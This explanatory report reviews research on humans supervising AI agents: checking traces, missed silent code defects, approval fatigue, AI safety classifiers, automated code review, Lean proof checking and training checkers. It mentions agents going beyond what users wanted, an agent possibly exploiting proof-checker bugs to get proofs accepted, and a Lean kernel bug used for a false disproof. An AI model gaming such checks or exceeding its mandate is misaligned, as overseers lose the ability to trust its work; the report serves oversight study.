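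The aquarium task also had hidden choices. Prices varied by day, and residents of Washington State paid less. The three people who noticed the daily prices each wanted a different calculation, so the agent could not have satisfied all of them without asking. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues concluded that an interface should list the assumptions an agent makes, since a user can't foresee all of them and would tire of answering a question about each.

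In the second study, people judged an agent's finished runs using one of three displays. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps. The second was a short text with statements linked to screenshots. The third, a "specification", listed what a correct answer required, whether the agent had met each requirement, and what the agent had assumed. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

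| Display | Judged correctly when the agent was wrong | Judged correctly when the agent was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 | 11 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Linked text | 12 of 23 | 10 of 12 | 6.5 minutes |
| Specification | 15 of 23 | 12 of 12 | 8.7 minutes |

Participants used each display on different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the differences between displays. The flowchart may also have done badly because it shows an agent's process more clearly than its mistakes. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the process looked reasonable, but an agent can follow a reasonable process and still carry out a step badly.

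For the third study, the researchers combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement took the user to the relevant text and screenshot. Twelve new participants each judged four runs with this interface and four with the basic trace, and half the answers in each set were wrong. The first two rows of the table are again calculated from the published averages.

| | Basic trace | New interface |
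|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error, from 1 to 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

People caught the same number of errors with the new interface as without it. Their accuracy rose slightly, by 0.18 standard deviations, entirely because they raised two fewer false alarms. They found errors 0.65 standard deviations faster, but the time saved across all answers was only about 5%. When they missed an error, they were 0.85 standard deviations more confident in their judgement. This extra confidence is harmful if it stops someone from asking for a second opinion.

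The checklist's design may explain the extra confidence. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues prepared it by hand from the agent's own reasoning, so if the agent wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick beside it. The researchers suspect that these ticks reassured people. An interface that checked each requirement independently might avoid the problem, but the study did not test one.

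The study had only 12 participants, too few to settle much. The 95% confidence interval for the effect on accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, which covers anything from moderate harm to a large benefit. The interval for the time taken to catch an error also includes zero. If judgements were independent, reliably detecting a rise in accuracy from 73% to 77% would take about 1,700 judgements per interface, and this study had 48. Participants could also use a browser, and many checked the answer by doing the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the interfaces. The study gives no good reason to expect that people will catch more errors with a better trace, but it doesn't rule that out.

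### Feeling vigilant and catching silent defects

A person can check work actively and still not test the part that is wrong. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) therefore separately measured how well people thought they had checked, what they did to check, and whether they fixed the defect.

Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python completed six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent's code was correct in one task, had a defect that the automatic checks caught in another, and had a defect that they missed in the remaining one. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functions, so a pass did not guarantee that the code was right.

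People readily found the defects that made the checks fail. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones, or 39%. Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far each attempt got:

| Outcome | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Ran only the compulsory checks | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Tested for a specific problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
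| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In one task, the agent's code added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose the error, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero. In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced any evidence that could have revealed the defect. So an interface that pointed out untested requirements might help more than one that made existing results easier to read.

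After 34 of 43 misses, participants rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves almost a point more thorough on the one they fixed. Neither eye movements nor heart rate reliably distinguished fixed defects from missed ones. Time did distinguish them, with people spending 10.8 minutes on the defects they fixed and 5.8 on those they missed, but part of that difference is surely repair time.

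Programming skill seemed to matter more than familiarity with agents. The seven advanced programmers fixed 57% of silent defects, compared with 17% for the six beginners, while people who often used agents did no better than those who seldom did. The share of defects fixed also rose from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after participants had seen how their first three solutions turned out. Practice may explain some of that improvement.

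The 39% average could have been very different with other defects, since participants fixed 8% of the defects in one task and 75% in another. One participant said the tasks didn't seem important enough to deserve much effort. People might check more carefully at work, or less carefully when nobody has warned them that the tests are incomplete.

### Preventing errors instead of catching them

If people miss so many errors in finished work, their time may be better spent before the work begins. In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies, which differed in how people divided the work with the agent and how closely they stayed involved.

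When people supervised agents through a plan, the agents took problematic actions less often. Planning did not help people as much with stopping or correcting such an action once it became visible. Chen and colleagues conclude that strategy affected how many problems people faced more reliably than how well they dealt with them. People also needed to recognise that a risky moment called for a decision, and having more controls did not ensure that they would.

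This fits what the developers told Dhanorkar and colleagues, that they spent effort on planning so they would have less to review and repair. Users also seem to take plans seriously. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code offers for approval but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions. This may be because plans are in plain language and most users have opinions about what they want. Some rejections must reflect changed minds or matters of taste, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch errors.

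Planning can't settle many important choices, such as what to do about the aquarium's missing price, because they arise only once the agent is at work. People may also trust an agent too much after helping to plan its task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues cite a study by He and colleagues in which helping to plan did not lead people to trust the agent appropriately.

### Approval fatigue

Approval requests are for decisions that a plan can't foresee, but frequent requests lead to approval fatigue, where people stop reading them closely. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of requests, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97%.

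A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless, because most requests are probably safe. To find out whether they are careless, someone has to plant an unsafe request and see whether they approve it.

Anthropic studied 1,053 paid testers as they worked on a coding task without knowing what the study was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. An AI classifier, which decides whether each action is safe enough to proceed, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

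Testers who met the dangerous command early in a session caught it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who met it after 50 or more requests. Fatigue could explain that fall, but it can't explain why most testers missed the command near the start. Some may not have understood it. OpenAI, which makes a rival coding agent called Codex, says lack of expertise and fatigue both lead users to approve commands without understanding the consequences.

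The testers added very little to the classifier, catching 6 of the 116 dangerous commands it let through. Requiring both the classifier and a person to approve every action would have stopped 943 dangerous commands instead of 937, but it would have interrupted people throughout the session.

This experiment was large, but Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial reason to want fewer interruptions. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose by approving. They also saw every request, whereas a person who saw only the few that a classifier flagged as doubtful might give each one more thought. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against asking people about every request, but it doesn't measure how well they would judge a small, well-chosen set.

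In Anthropic's earlier tests, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In the cases it missed, it usually identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic advises people to keep reviewing high-stakes changes to infrastructure themselves.

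Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions in which users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4% of those that used the classifier. Users chose their own settings, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves, so the classifier may not account for the whole difference.

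Many users turn off permission requests for some or all commands. By June 2026, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written rules that let some commands run without approval. Most of those rules were broad enough to permit nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of its own internal users allowed every command beginning with "python", which can start a program that does almost anything.

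Yet 70.1% of the software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they paid close attention to permission requests. The survey and Anthropic's experiment covered different people, but the contrast between their results resembles the misplaced confidence in the silent-defect study.

People can supervise an agent without approving each action. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions. jc-aiwiki's *Measuring agent autonomy*, a set of notes on the same study, puts the figure above 40% for the most experienced users. But the rate of interruptions also rose with experience, from 5% to about 9%. Experienced users may be replacing routine approvals with occasional interventions. The figures don't show whether they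 intervene at the right moments.

One compromise is for agents to ask for confirmation only before actions that would be hard to undo. Changkun, a software blogger, describes a study in which confirming work at such points cut task completion time by 13.5%, and 81% of participants preferred it to the alternatives. Early confirmation can save time because people have less work to redo when they catch a mistake sooner. These results don't show that the process is safer, since people could still approve the wrong actions.

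### Designing around the supervisor's limits

Mitchell and colleagues argue that companies should treat a supervisor's attention and skill as limits that a system has to stay within. Their proposals fall into six groups. Most come from research on other kinds of automation, and the studies of agents described above are relevant to only some of them.

| Group | Examples | Evidence from people supervising agents |
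|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording a decision before seeing the agent's; asking what an approval depends on; requiring verification before a major action | Frequent approval requests worked badly; the studies did not test the other two |
| Decision design | Limits on what an agent may do unasked; automatic checks; batch review; clearer interfaces | An AI classifier caught far more than testers did; a clearer trace caught no more errors; no direct test of batch review |
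| Behavioural monitoring | Tracking review times and rejections; planting known errors | Planted commands exposed poor checking; nobody tested whether monitoring improves it |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI; practice in evaluating output | Detection rose after feedback in one small study |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Testers caught less after many requests; no test of breaks |
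| Role design | Choosing qualified supervisors; separating them from people who gain from approval; removing output targets | Skilled programmers caught more; no test of incentives |

Planting errors, or "canaries" as Mitchell and colleagues call them, is the most immediately appealing approach. It directly measures how often a supervisor catches errors, and a missed canary could prompt a break or retraining. It might also keep people alert, but perhaps not for long. In the silent-defect study, participants who had just seen the agent's code fail its checks fixed the next silent defect in 12 of 24 attempts. When they had completed a task with correct code in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. Those 11 attempts came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. If the drop is real, occasional canaries would be better for finding inattentive supervisors than for keeping them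 attentive.

Other forms of monitoring are easier to misread. One new measure that Mitchell and colleagues propose is whether supervisors ask for more information as the stakes rise. But in the silent-defect study, people went beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of 71 attempts and still missed most of the defects. A count of their checks would have made them look diligent. Review time can also mislead, because a supervisor who knows about the target can leave the window open. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that people may learn to satisfy such measures without checking better, and that employers could use the data to judge workers' performance.

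They also respond to the objection that better tools and more transparency would be enough. They agree that tools are necessary but point out that explanations still require an alert reader, and that no display can make up for a supervisor who lacks the skill to judge the work or has been approving requests for hours. This argument rests partly on the claim that people's skills fade as they use AI, which needs separate evidence. The approval experiment supports the part about long sessions.

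Poor supervision could also make agents harder to supervise. Developers often train AI systems on human feedback, and if they count a tired person's approval as a sign of good work, training may favour confident, easily skimmed summaries over ones that invite scrutiny. Supervisors would then approve even more, and the next round of training would strengthen the effect. Mitchell and colleagues raise this as a risk but have not measured it. A developer could test for it by planting the same errors before and after each round of training and counting how many the supervisors approve.

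## Can the work be made easier to check?

Even with clearer displays and better-timed approvals, a person still has to read and judge what an agent did. An agent could reduce that reading by delivering its work with evidence that a machine can test. This approach is most advanced in software and mathematics.

### Tests, specifications and automated review

Programmers used machines to check code long before AI wrote any of it. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (Maddila, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2025) describes three kinds of automatic check at Meta. Linters scan the text of a program for suspicious patterns, such as an undefined variable. Build checks confirm that the program compiles. Tests run the program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

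Tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, looked at 14,446 fixes by coding agents that had passed the tests of a well-known benchmark. A stricter set of tests rejected 18.6% of them.

A specification states what the software should do. Some are executable, which means a program can turn them into tests. Zietsman (2026) gives an example for software that splits a list into pages: given 10 items and a page size of 5, the last page shows items 6 to 10. A person who agrees with that sentence doesn't have to read the code to find out whether it handles the case.

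In automated review, an AI model reads a proposed change and comments on it, as CriticGPT did. The model can find problems that nobody wrote a test for. But its verdict is a judgment and may differ from one run to the next, whereas a well-made test gives the same result every time.

### A company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of doubling the number of code changes they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average active developer went from 21.2 changes a month to 44.3. AI accounts for at least a 1.5-fold increase and possibly the whole rise. The range is uncertain because some of the rise came to all developers at once and could have had other causes.

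Across the company, changes grew by a factor of 3.1 and reviewers by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes. The share of changes reviewed by an AI tool rose from about 19% to 84%. The table starts from 100 changes and applies the published percentages for human review to the growth in volume.

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All changes | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
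| A person approved without comment | 50 | 146 |
| No person reviewed | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more changes than before, almost entirely because there were more reviewers. The median reviewer still commented on about three changes a month. The number of changes that went through without a written human comment rose fourfold, from 61 to 245. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61.

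Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. Tests and AI review may have made up for the lost human attention, or the earlier human reviews may have rarely caught the kind of fault that leads to a reversal. He and colleagues warn that many defects never lead to a reversal, and that the reversal rate doesn't measure how hard the code will be to maintain. They found no sudden drop in quality, but a slow decline is still possible.

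This company put no limit on spending on AI tools, so it may not be typical. Studies of public projects disagree about whether human review is shrinking. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. People reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI authorship, but fewer than 30% of those from the most heavily automated contributors. By contrast, in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026) found that the share of merged agent-written changes in their sample that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, the same as for human-written changes.

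Part of the disagreement is over who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of agent-written changes, the only person who looked at the change was the developer who had started the agent. The comparable figure for human-written changes was 21.5%. Agents' changes get more independent review than people's if that developer counts as an independent reviewer, and less if not.

### When automated help adds to the reading

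AI review produces comments that people also have to check. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 89% of developers reported checking whether AI comments on the changes they reviewed were valid. Interviews suggested that developers often turned to AI review because they already had too much to read, but the study did not support the idea that AI review removes that problem.

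Meta ran into a similar difficulty with a tool that drafted a fix when a reviewer commented on a code change, to save the author from writing one. Maddila and colleagues tested it in a randomised trial and found that reviews took over 5% longer because reviewers were stopping to check the AI's fixes. In a second trial, they showed the fixes to authors but collapsed them in the reviewers' view, and review times no longer rose. This left the author to judge the fixes, which were no easier to verify, but the author knew the code best and would otherwise have had to write the fix. Both trials measured time, so they don't show whether reviewers caught more or fewer errors.

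*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 review conversations from 300 open-source projects, up to November 2025. Developers adopted 56.5% of the code suggestions that people made and 16.6% of those that AI agents made. The adopted AI suggestions added more length and complexity to the code than the adopted human ones did.

A rejected suggestion isn't necessarily wrong. Between 85% and 87% of the conversations that an AI agent started ended with its first comment, so developers may have ignored some good advice. It is also easier to ignore a bot than a colleague whose approval you need. Still, if developers don't act on five suggestions in six, reading them takes up attention that the tool was supposed to save.

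More than 95% of the AI agents' comments were about defects in the code or ways to improve it. Human reviewers also asked why the author had made certain choices and explained how things worked. Agarwal and colleagues note that teams rely on review to spread knowledge and train newcomers, and a tool that only finds bugs would do neither.

Newer models still miss many errors. Shen and colleagues had three of Anthropic's Claude 5.5 models review 90 fixes that had passed the benchmark's tests. By a stricter standard, 55 were wrong and 35 were correct. Each model worked at three levels of effort. Across the nine settings, the models rejected 41% of the wrong fixes and 9% of the correct ones. The best setting rejected 55% of the wrong ones. Reviews by the largest model cost about nine cents each, so a team could afford one for every change, but it would be unwise to rely on them in place of other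 checks. Two of the three researchers work for a company whose software uses AI review in this way, so they have little reason to exaggerate its failures.

For 32 of the 55 wrong fixes in the same experiment, the original bug report may not have asked for the behaviour that the stricter test checked. An AI reviewer that accepted one of these fixes may therefore have judged it correctly given the information it had.

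### Bugs that depend on an unwritten rule

Zietsman ran three small experiments on what AI reviewers miss when nobody has written down the intended behaviour. Each experiment used five short functions, with one bug planted in each. An AI model reviewed every function five times without a specification, and a set of written scenarios tested the same functions automatically.

The bugs in the first experiment were textbook mistakes, such as getting leap years wrong, and Claude found all five every time. In the second, the code broke industry conventions, such as how bond traders estimate an interest rate that falls between two known ones. At first, the descriptions inside the functions stated the conventions, so Claude could compare the code with them. Zietsman realised that these descriptions were specifications and removed them. Claude then found three of the bugs in every run and another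 in four out of five runs. It never found the interest-rate bug, but raised a different concern and declared the function correct.

The third experiment used reviewers from several companies. The table gives the number of runs, out of five, in which each found the bug.

| Rule that the code broke | Claude | Codex | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
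| When the "gas day" starts in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Order of diagnosis codes in medical records | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check digit in ship identity numbers | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The aviation bug swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft, giving jets 45 minutes instead of 30. Claude presented the swapped figures as the official rule in all five runs. Gemini caught the mistake every time, so having a second model from another company review the work can help, but no reviewer caught the error in the medical codes.

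The written scenarios caught every bug in all three experiments, but Zietsman knew where the bugs were when designing the test, so that score was almost guaranteed. The pattern in the bugs that AI missed is more informative, though it comes from only 15 functions. Newer models will have learned more published conventions, but they can't learn a rule that a company has never written down, and neither could a human reviewer from outside the company.

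Asking the agent to write its own tests may not help. Zietsman cites a 2025 study in which tests written by language models tended to share the models' blind spots. If an agent's code wrongly requires 45 minutes of reserve fuel for jets, its test will probably require 45 minutes too, and the code will pass. Someone who knows the rule has to supply it or at least read the test, which is much less work than reading the program.

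### How a proof checker works

In mathematics, one sentence can be a complete specification. A theorem's statement fixes exactly what a proof has to establish, and a program called a proof assistant can check whether it does. The one that appears in most recent AI work is Lean, which is also a programming language. Checking a theorem in Lean goes as follows:

1. Someone writes the definitions and the statement of the theorem in Lean's language.
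2. A person or an AI agent writes a proof that includes every step, even those that a textbook would skip.
3. A small program at Lean's core, the kernel, tests whether each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions and earlier results.
4. If any step fails, Lean rejects the proof.

It makes no difference to the kernel who wrote the proof or how persuasive it looks.

According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. When Andrew Wiles announced a proof in 1993, several mathematicians examined it for two months before one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap. Wiles published a corrected proof of 129 pages in 1995. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof, which dozens of Claude agents had written in 11 days. This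 proof has 13 million lines and uses 29,500 intermediate theorems.

According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, people sometimes commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the goal. Agents usually checked one another's intermediate statements before trying to prove them and found several that were false. These checks saved effort, but the result doesn't depend on them, because a sound kernel would have rejected any proof of a false statement.

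Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, did the same for a much longer proof. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and the original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce 43.1 million lines of Lean. The work exposed many small mistakes in the published articles, along with 34 departures from them that were more noteworthy. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report proving by a different route in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*.

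Software can also be proved correct. De Moura (2026), Lean's chief architect, reports in *Lean* that a general-purpose AI model rewrote zlib, a widely used compression library, in Lean and proved the new code correct for every possible input, which no set of tests could establish. Compression suits proof because its main requirement is easy to state: unpacking a compressed file must give back the original.

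### What people still have to read

A proof checker can't verify whether the formal statement is the one somebody meant to prove. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and make the human responsible for it.

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a two-line version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. Lean counts zero as a natural number, so setting a, b and c to zero gives a counterexample. This error would do little harm, because nobody could prove the statement. A statement that is true but too weak is more dangerous. Suppose the statement covered only exponents divisible by 4, a case Fermat proved. An agent could supply a short, valid proof, Lean would accept it, and a careless reader might believe the whole theorem had been checked.

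In October 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290, the code does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI never said that it did. One paper claims to prove a conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only one of the paper's corollaries.

The statement of Fermat's Last Theorem is easy to check. It fits on one line, and an automatic comparison confirmed that it matches the version in Mathlib, a library of definitions that human experts have examined. The classification is harder to check because its statement has to define every group on the list. Buzzard counts about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, all written by AI. He had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the 26 exceptional groups.

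Even so, there is far less to read. At 200 lines an hour, an invented but plausible pace, a specialist could read the 5,600 lines in 28 hours, while the whole proof would take more than a century of full-time work. The proof is also evidence that the definitions are right. If one of them were wrong, the list would probably leave out a real group, and the theorem would then be false and impossible to prove. Buzzard considers this by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. However, the proof wouldn't reveal an error that made the statement weaker but still true.

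People also have to trust the kernel. The release note for Lean (2026) version 4.32.2 describes a bug that let a malicious program get the kernel to accept a proof of anything, including a contradiction. According to de Moura's account, quoted by skybrian in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the bug came to light through a false "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a famous open problem, that Ramana Kumar published in July 2026. Kumar had produced the disproof with AI help, and it exploited the bug. Lean's developers released a fix an hour after receiving a report.

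A separately written checker called nanoda did not have the same bug, which is a good reason to use more than one checker. Using two checkers isn't a complete defence, since Kumar also showed that a single proof could exploit different bugs in both. Anthropic ran its proof of Fermat's Last Theorem through two external checkers, including nanoda.

Errors can also enter outside the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), the security company Trail of Bits got Lean to display a few nonsensical lines as a checked proof by exploiting a mismatch between the definition of a text operation and the compiled code that carried it out. But the proof relied on an extra axiom, which amounts to trusting the compiler, and anyone who used Lean to list the proof's axioms would have seen it. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms.

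Such flaws matter more when agents write the proofs, because a mathematician has little reason to look for bugs in a proof checker, but an agent rewarded for getting a proof accepted might find one by accident or by searching.

Someone also has to run the check. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking Anthropic's 13 million lines, and Buzzard declined to vouch for them until the company lent a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

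### Why most work has no such statement

Nobody can define a good market report or legal brief as precisely as mathematicians can state Fermat's Last Theorem, which fits on one line because words such as "whole number" and "power" already have exact meanings. What a client wants depends partly on choices that come up only during the work, such as how to treat the aquarium's missing child price, and partly on the customs of a trade, such as the fuel rule. A machine can confirm that a forecast follows from its assumptions, but somebody has to judge whether those assumptions are realistic.

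Specifications also take time to write and to check. They save a checker time only if

time to check the specification + time to judge what it leaves out < time to check the work itself.

A specification is far shorter than a proof of 43 million lines, but a full specification for a two-page memo might be longer than the memo itself.

Scientific papers fall in between. A machine can rerun the code behind a paper and recalculate its figures, but whether the findings matter is a question of judgement, and experts often disagree. The AI conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about a tenth of its submissions in 2014 and again in 2021. Both times, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

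In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) therefore assessed individual criticisms instead of overall verdicts. Forty-five scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals, judging whether each was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. On a score combining the three, an AI reviewer built on GPT-5.2 reached 60.0%, compared with 48.2% for the best-rated human reviewer of each paper. Reviewers built on Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro did about as well as the best-rated human reviewers.

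The comparison probably makes the AI reviewers look better than they are. Their instructions limited them to five points, and they averaged 4.2, while human reviews averaged 8.8. A reviewer who lists only the strongest objections will make better points on average than one who adds every small correction. The AI reviewers also made more incorrect criticisms than the best human. Most of these came from not knowing a subfield's methods, losing track of long documents or treating minor issues as serious. The first of these problems resembles what happened with Zietsman's trade conventions.

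Two AI reviewers raised similar points 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. A second AI reviewer therefore adds less than a second person would. But about a quarter of the AI criticisms were unlike any the human reviewers made, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel should bring in new objections.

Someone still has to decide which criticisms are sound. The scientists spent 469 hours rating them, or about nine and a half minutes each. At that rate, an expert would need about 40 minutes to assess a typical AI review.

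Checking an AI's work could take less time if the AI provides tests that others can rerun. An AI reviewing a paper objected that a program for simulating molecules could fail when its input data became too similar. It quoted the relevant line of code and reported that running the calculation on such a case produced an error. The researchers who wrote the paper could repeat that run without trusting the reviewer. To decide whether the failure affected their conclusions, they would still need to know how often such cases arise in real simulations.

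## Does training make people better checkers?

Tests and proof checkers reduce what people have to read, but someone still has to judge the rest, and how well they do it depends partly on what they know and have practised. Employers and lawmakers often recommend training, which can mean several different things. The table illustrates them with a person who checks expense claims that an agent has processed.

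| Kind of training | What the checker would learn | How it should help |
|---|---|---|
| General AI literacy | AI models can invent figures and sound certain about them | Brings trust down to a realistic level |
| Lessons on where one system fails | This agent often misreads handwritten receipts | Directs attention to the claims most likely to be wrong |
| Practice with deliberate errors | Which planted mistakes they missed in 50 practice claims | Builds the habit of checking |
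| Expertise in the subject | The tax rules on travel and entertainment | Lets the checker recognise a wrong answer unaided |

A course can also raise a checker's hit rate merely by making them more suspicious. Much of the research on training can't rule this out because it doesn't measure false alarms.

### General AI literacy

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 doctors that ran in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All of them had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor then diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

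The researchers randomly assigned half the doctors to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Those doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, while doctors with error-free recommendations scored 84.9%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the whole gap came from the three altered cases, the doctors lost an average of 28 points on each.

Twenty hours of training didn't make doctors immune to bad advice, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because it had no untrained group. Automation bias also may not explain the whole gap between the two groups' scores. One group had useful help on six cases and the other on only three, so the second group's lower scores may partly reflect having less help, rather than accepting errors. A third group working without AI would have separated these two effects.

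Other trials also lack an untrained group for comparison. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians* examined whether AI training leads to better diagnosis, but all 60 of its doctors had the training. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 trained doctors judged six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which was faulty in three of them. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light rating for each recommendation, based on the combined scores of three other AI models. They did significantly better than trained doctors who saw only the recommendations. The training had evidently left room for improvement, and a timely warning could help, although its reliability depends on the models that produce it.

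Training people to use AI might even make them worse at checking it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) reviews an earlier field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants at Boston Consulting Group a business problem that GPT-4 was likely to get wrong. Consultants working without AI were right about 84% of the time, those with GPT-4 about 70%, and those with GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting only about 60%. Learning to get more out of the model may have made the last group more confident in it.

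Many courses measure AI literacy with a questionnaire instead of testing what people can do. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people acted out the training of a language model and afterwards averaged 55.2 on an AI-literacy scale, compared with 51.4 for a control group. They scored higher on understanding data and how AI works. They averaged 5.53 on recognising when AI is trying to persuade them, against 5.42 for the control group, a difference that chance could explain. Peh and colleagues cite a review that found 16 AI-literacy scales, only three of which tested what people could do. Most of the others ask people to rate themselves, and a course can make someone feel well informed without making them better at finding an error in a report.

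### Lessons on where a particular system fails

Knowing that AI makes mistakes doesn't tell a checker where to look. Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, tried to write more specific lessons automatically. Their method has four steps:

1. Some people do the task without AI, and others do it with AI but without any lesson. The researchers record who relied on the AI and who was right.
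2. Software searches for groups of similar cases in which people rely on the AI when they would do better alone, or ignore it when they should not.
3. A language model describes each group in plain words and refines the description by comparing it with similar cases outside the group.
4. New users learn the resulting rules before they start work.

The software chooses groups by how much a rule would help:

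gain from a rule = mistakes people make now − mistakes they would make if they followed it.

Suppose people accept the AI's answer on 100 foggy photographs and get 30 wrong, but would get only 20 wrong by themselves. A rule to ignore the AI in fog would prevent 10 mistakes. If people already ignored it in fog, the rule would prevent no mistakes, however bad the AI was.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons by having people look for traffic lights in noisy images taken from a car. Accuracy was about 5% higher among people who had a lesson than among those who had none. The rules could be for relying on the AI as well as for ignoring it, so the improvement is unlikely to come from people becoming more suspicious of the AI in general.

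On multiple-choice exam questions, the same kind of lesson had no effect. Showing people the rules' recommendations during the task, without a lesson beforehand, lowered their accuracy. Perhaps the model's failures on exam questions didn't fall into groups that a person could recognise. A question that a language model will get wrong may look just like one it will get right, whereas fog is easy to see. The confidence-based routing rules described earlier failed on hard tasks for a similar reason.

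People also have to understand the lesson. In an earlier version of the training, described in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), people practised on chosen examples and had to work out for themselves what each group of examples had in common. Only half described the groups correctly, and that half performed significantly better than the rest, so Mozannar and colleagues later had a language model write the descriptions.

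Katie Gray and colleagues taught people to spot a different sort of weakness, the flaws that AI image generators leave in faces, such as odd hair or the wrong number of teeth. Their 2025 study had 664 participants, and the lesson took about five minutes. People of ordinary ability recognised 31% of the AI-generated faces as fake without the lesson and 51% with it. For "super-recognisers", who have an exceptional ability to remember faces, the figure rose from 41% to 64%.

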